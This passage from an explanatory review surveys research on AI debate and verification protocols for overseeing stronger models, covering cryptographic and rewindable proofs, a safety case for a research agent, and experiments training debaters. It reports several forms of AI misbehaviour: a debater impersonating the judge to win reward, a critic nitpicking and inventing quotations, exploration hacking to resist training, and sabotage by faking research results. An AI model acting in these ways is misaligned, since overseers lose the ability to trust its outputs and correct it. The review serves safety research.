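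Chen and colleagues think this is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. However, voting doesn't make the contract task robust. If 101 people judge each clause and all of them reject one, Alice can reverse that majority by misreporting only 51 of the 101,000 answers, or about 0.05%. The judge would then need roughly 4,000 checks, four times as many as asking one person about each clause. More raters wouldn't help, because Alice could always concentrate her errors on a single clause.

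For random checks to work, Alice must also commit to all her answers before she learns which ones the judge will check, and the judge must know that she asked the right questions and that her answers lead to the result she claims. The second requirement no longer involves people, because once Alice's recorded answers replace the oracle, the rest is an ordinary computation to which the classical algebraic methods apply.

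The simplest protocol to describe uses cryptography:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question to a person, with its answer.
2. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, made with a hash function. She can't feasibly find a different list with the same fingerprint.
3. She proves to the judge that she knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the program output yes. Kilian's method from 1992 keeps this proof short.
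4. The judge picks 2/ε positions at random. Alice reveals those entries and shows that they match the fingerprint.
5. The judge puts those questions to people and rejects if any answer differs from hers.

If more than a fraction ε of Alice's answers are false, the random checks miss every false one at most about 14% of the time, and repeating the protocol can make this chance arbitrarily small. But an honest Alice can also lose. If ε is 10% and she predicts people's answers correctly 99% of the time, she will fail at least one of the 20 checks about 18% of the time.

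### What the judge pays

The paper gives four protocols. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of human questions in the full computation, and D is the computation's depth, meaning the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The questions are arranged in d levels, and each question can depend only on answers from earlier levels. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

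| Setting | Who can't cheat | Judge's time | Human questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions independent of earlier answers | any Alice | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust, with d levels of questions | any Alice | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Robust, with cryptography | an Alice limited to polynomial time | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Oracle given by a low-degree polynomial, with cryptography | an Alice limited to polynomial time | n | 1 |

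The judge has to do much more mechanical work if the protocol avoids cryptography. With a million human questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 10%, the term εℓD is ten million, while 1/ε is only ten. The judge can reduce the mechanical work by running the protocol with a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 10% errors also tolerates 0.1%. At ε = 0.1%, the first term falls to 100,000 but 1/ε rises to 1,000, which is a poor trade when people have to answer the questions.

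The last protocol doesn't need robustness. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, any false set of answers differs from the true one at almost every point, so one random check is enough. But the random point usually doesn't stand for a real question, so a person couldn't supply the answer. The method is better suited to databases, which programmers can convert into polynomials. Chen and colleagues see it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

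*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that an answer is genuine without asking the oracle again, so Alice can prove that she holds a signed answer to every question. This works for fragile computations such as the contract and needs no opponent, but the judge has to trust the signer. It also doesn't save human effort, because somebody has to answer and sign all 1,000 questions, whereas in the other protocols Alice predicts most of the answers. Signing makes more sense when the oracle is a database, or when a laboratory has to run its tests anyway.

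All of these protocols also assume that the judge has the program Alice is supposed to run. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to check a task that nobody knows how to write as a program.

### Restoring Alice to an earlier state

Hash functions stop Alice from changing her answers, but they rest on unproved assumptions. Guan and colleagues consider this a growing risk, citing AI-discovered results from October 2026. If correct, those results refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard satisfiability is to solve, and lead to a faster algorithm for a problem behind much of today's cryptography.

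Their alternative relies on developers' control of the machine an AI runs on. Developers can save the AI's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. As with separate copies in cross-examination, Alice can't remember the first question when she answers the second.

Guan and colleagues call the result a *rewindable interactive proof*:

1. Alice records the whole computation, including her answers to the human questions. She encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. She doesn't send it.
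2. The judge saves her state.
3. Whenever the judge wants to read a symbol of the encoded record, the judge restores that state and asks for that symbol only. Alice can't adapt her reply to the judge's other questions, so she might as well have fixed the whole text beforehand.
4. The judge uses algebraic tests to check that the record follows the program, with Alice's answers in place of the oracle.
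5. The judge chooses some human questions at random, recovers Alice's answers from the record and compares them with what people say.

For a program with S steps, an input of length n and an output of length m, the honest Alice's time is linear in n + m + S, plus a small term for the checks. The earlier protocols guarantee only that her time is polynomial. The judge must first process the program once, which takes about as long as running it. After that, the judge's time on each input is about n + m + 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, however long the program runs.

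The judge asks humans O(1/ε) questions. One run takes about 1.8/ε questions, or 18 when ε is 10%, and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time. Seven such runs take 126 questions and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 2,000. The guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power.

This method fails if Alice has any memory outside the restored state. An AI agent that could save a note to a file or send a message over a network might learn what the judge had asked before the last restoration and adjust its answers. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers she uses. These conditions are easier to meet for a model that developers run in isolation than for an agent with access to outside tools. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although each restoration of a real model means copying its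 state.

### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that guesses the digit from only six pixels of an image. It was right for 59.4% of random sets of six pixels. The computation queried it on many such sets from one image and checked whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The number of sets ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

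Over 50 images, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier at every size, with the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. At the largest size, this was about 840,000 times fewer than the full computation needed. The query count follows from the robustness of the task. The median ε was about 0.31, and the probability that 77 random checks all miss errors that common is about 2⁻⁴¹.

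The savings in time were much smaller. With 256 sets, the judge took about 7,000 times as long as direct evaluation. The judge was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million sets, and at 67 million took about an eighth of the time. Alice took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the largest sizes. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance and each lookup took less than a billionth of a second. If each answer took a person a minute, 256 answers would take more than four hours and 76 about an hour and a quarter.

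In a separate test on a computation with no oracle, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with Flock, a recent cryptographic proof system. Rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster because Alice didn't have to hash her record and the protocol could use a lower security level. A lower level is enough because a rewound Alice gets only one attempt, which the judge sees, while a cryptographic prover can keep trying in private until it finds a proof that happens to pass.

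The digit test gives little evidence about whether real oversight tasks are robust enough. Guan and colleagues chose images for which ε was at least one eighth at the smallest size, and they calculated ε from the full set of answers, which a judge wouldn't normally have. The judge also could have found the majority guess without a prover, by sampling about 76 sets of pixels and counting the guesses. The judge needs Alice's help when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test included neither.

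## What training and experiments show about limited debaters

A theorem can show that an honest debater has a winning strategy and that a real system has enough compute to run it, but not that training will find it. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat debate as a game and note that the side arguing for the right answer can always expect the higher payoff, even if it is limited to strategies it has the compute to run. They offer this as a justification for self-play, in which a model trains by arguing both sides. But reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that a model already tries occasionally, so rewarding the honest strategy has no effect if the model never tries it.

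### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developers train it through debate, continue the training while it is in use, and accept a paper only if it survives several debates. Buhl and colleagues assume that effective sabotage would take many bad actions, so debate doesn't have to catch every error.

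Even if honesty is the equilibrium for debaters with realistic computing limits, the developers still have to establish three things about training:

1. Some efficient pair of models comes close to a global equilibrium. For prover-estimator debate, "efficient" means that Bob needs at most polynomially more computation than Alice. This calls for a proof.
2. Training has settled into a local equilibrium. Developers can check whether further training still brings gains.
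3. This local equilibrium is close to a global one.

The third is the hardest. As evidence that training could find a global equilibrium in reasonable time, Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can quickly solve games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table. They call this evidence weak because a debate's strategies don't fit in a table. Debaters might also need enormous trees of argument to justify what they know from experience. Finally, a model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for this, such as training Bob further against a frozen Alice, but they know of no robust way to rule it out. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

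### Learning with too many strategies to list

A debater that can send any 1,000-bit message has about 10³⁰¹ options. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether players can learn a game with that many options without considering each one. They measure learning by *regret*, which is how much more a player would have scored by always sending the single message that was best in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

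Standard learning algorithms do at least some computation for every possible message in every round. Chen and colleagues instead give each player an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play in one step. An earlier result shows that, even with such an oracle, a fast algorithm can still have regret of about √N, where N is the number of possible messages. For 1,000-bit messages, that is about 10¹⁵⁰. Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses solves this problem, because an opponent then can't easily exploit the player's choices. Regret after T rounds is then at most about √(T ln N). If the payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, average regret per round for 1,000-bit messages falls below 0.1 after roughly 70,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

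The noisy method was already known. Chen and colleagues' new algorithm also limits *internal regret*, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one message with another. Limiting internal regret matters most in games that aren't zero-sum. Debate is zero-sum, so limiting ordinary regret is enough.

The theorem counts each call to the oracle as one step, however hard the best reply is to find. In the factoring debate, Bob's best reply is the interval that contains the factor, which he can't find. The theorem shows that learning can succeed despite a huge number of possible messages, but its oracle removes the difficulty that obfuscated arguments create.

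Chen and colleagues also ran 100 small debates with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, as both debaters and the judge. They didn't train any model. Adding noise to the rewards and to the debaters' choice of words made correct verdicts more common, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

### When a critic helps the judge

Most early experiments with language models used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage and the judge couldn't. Michael and others found in 2023 that debate helped when the debaters were people but not when GPT-4 replaced them, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Khan and others reported gains with AI debaters in 2024. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges did better with debaters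 trained to win, but not with a lone model trained to persuade. Also in 2024, Kenton and others let the judge see the same material as the debaters, and the gains were smaller and less consistent.

These experiments reveal little about computational limits. The judge is missing a quotation that the honest debater can find by reading the passage, so refuting a false claim about the passage doesn't take exponentially longer than making it.

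Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, come closer by hiding nothing from the judge. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge they tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference.

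Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They present this as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The hypothesis fits the theory well, because the protocols rely on Bob to find flaws that the judge would miss.

Extra rounds made no measurable difference in these debates. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also found that the number of turns had no effect in a small test with school mathematics problems. They note that extra turns should matter only for harder classes of problem, so their questions may have been too easy to show a benefit.

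A large gap in ability may make oversight fail even when a protocol works between near equals. Engels and others measured such gaps in 2025 with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate of four games at a given gap, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. This gap is between the overseer and the system, whereas Irving's concern about prover-estimator debate was a gap between the debaters that lets Alice hide things from Bob.

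People may also use debates differently from AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI advocate didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The human accuracy of 57.6% is low, but these people had to weigh a whole debate. In the theorems, people judge only the small question left at the end, and the study didn't measure how well they would do that.

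### Training Alice against a critic

The clearest evidence about training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob, on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of eight judge votes that she wins, and Bob gets the rest. The correct answers served only to measure progress.

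In a comparison run without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near that level as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training without Bob.

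To see whether the players were still improving, Kenton and colleagues matched earlier versions of each against later versions of the other. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, and neither showed any sign of cycling through the same strategies. Buhl and colleagues want this kind of evidence for a local equilibrium.

It doesn't look like an honest equilibrium, though. Bob learned to nitpick the wording of problems and rarely admitted that a solution was right, even when instructed to. He invented quotations when the judge was weakened. In early runs without a word limit on his critiques, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. A word limit is one such restraint, but it can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

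They also trained Bob separately with the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. So a debater can know the right verdict and still struggle to persuade the judge. Here, Bob probably struggled because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent, not because he couldn't locate a flaw.

A rebuttal from Alice helped a weak judge but not a stronger one, which gives some support to the idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge. But the game doesn't split claims into smaller ones. In the 2023 protocol, one wrong step settles the dispute, whereas in this game the verdict depends on the final answer, so a judge who accepts that one step is wrong may still have to solve the problem.

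The research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the favoured solutions more accurate, but favouring the most effective critiques added almost no further accuracy. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none, and concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice. The results may differ because selecting among existing answers can't show what new tricks Alice would learn over a long training run.

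Arcadia Alignment also saw how a lack of computation can hurt an honest critic. To save money, they gave Bob no private space to reason. As a result, he often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt him.

### Criticising the criticism

One response to a critic that invents flaws is to check its criticisms. In late 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find flaws in written mathematical proofs and grade them. A second model checked whether those flaws were real, and the result affected the first model's reward. The researchers then used the grading model to train another model to write proofs. The approach resembles debate because one AI system checks another's objections, but the two critics don't compete to win over a judge, and human experts graded proofs to start the process.

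Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, explore the hypothesis behind such methods, that criticising a critique can be easier than criticising the original work. This is plausible when the critique names a particular step, because the second critic can check that step and reject a false objection, as Kenton and colleagues' nitpicking Bob needed. But if the first critic missed a flaw, the second has no such step to check, and in an obfuscated argument a second critic of similar ability has no better way to find the error than the first. Success in mathematics therefore shows that models can learn to find and confirm many real errors, but not that they can find errors someone has made infeasible to locate.

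### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate itself. Alice and Bob began as two copies of Llama 3.2, a small open model with one billion parameters, and debated answers to QuALITY questions. At the end of each debate, two much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

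Bob's training used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between his probability and the truth, which is 0 for a perfect estimate and 0.25 for always saying 50%. He trained in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so she had at most 20 updates in the maximum of 100 iterations. She earned rewards for exposing Bob's bad estimates and for arguments that led to correct answers.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates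 stayed near 50% even though he had the passage.

Guan and Hou list four assumptions of the theory that failed in their experiment:

- **Accurate estimates:** Bob's estimates didn't reliably improve.
- **Stable arguments:** Alice's subclaims drifted away from the original claim.
- **Good responses to the opponent:** Alice barely adapted to Bob.
- **Reliable final judgements:** The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

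The second of these differs from stability in the theorem's sense, which concerns the effect of small errors in subclaims, because many of Alice's subclaims had no clear bearing on the conclusion. The training also departed from the theory by scoring Bob against the stronger models' verdict on each subclaim instead of giving him the opposite of Alice's payoff. This should have made his task easier, so his failure suggests the models lacked the basic skills for the game.

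Guan and Hou argue that the failures reflect a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, not only the models' small size. Their evidence doesn't separate the two explanations. They acknowledge that limited computing power probably contributed, that their debates were shallow, and that they didn't measure obfuscation. They describe two other training methods as baselines but report no results for them, so we can't tell whether these models could have learned the task another way.

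### Predictions that still need a test

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A critic who can recognise errors helps a weaker judge | Supported in three of five pairings on code and logic (Elasky and colleagues) |
| Training against an opponent makes the judge harder to fool | Supported in mathematics, with limits on Bob's critiques (Kenton and colleagues) |
| More rounds let the judge settle harder questions | Mixed results for rebuttals; little evidence on splitting claims |
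| Bob can learn estimates that Alice can't exploit | One attempt, in which neither side learned (Guan and Hou) |
| Obfuscated arguments win recursive debates between AI systems | No direct test |
| Most useful arguments are stable | No direct test |
| About ρᵈ debates are enough to catch a careful liar | No direct test |

UK AISI's agenda proposes testing stability by slightly changing the answers that people and AI systems give to subclaims and measuring how often the conclusion changes. The test wouldn't require training a debater, and it could show whether arguments in areas such as code review have enough redundancy for the newer protocols to accept them.

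The evidence on obfuscation is still mainly the worked examples from the human experiments that ended in 2020. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments, but no such set seems to have appeared by December 2026. The factoring debate could supply artificial questions, because a researcher who multiplied the primes would know which interval was false while both debaters had to guess. Realistic questions are harder to make because the researcher would need a long argument about code or science with a known flaw that neither model could find, even the one that wrote it.
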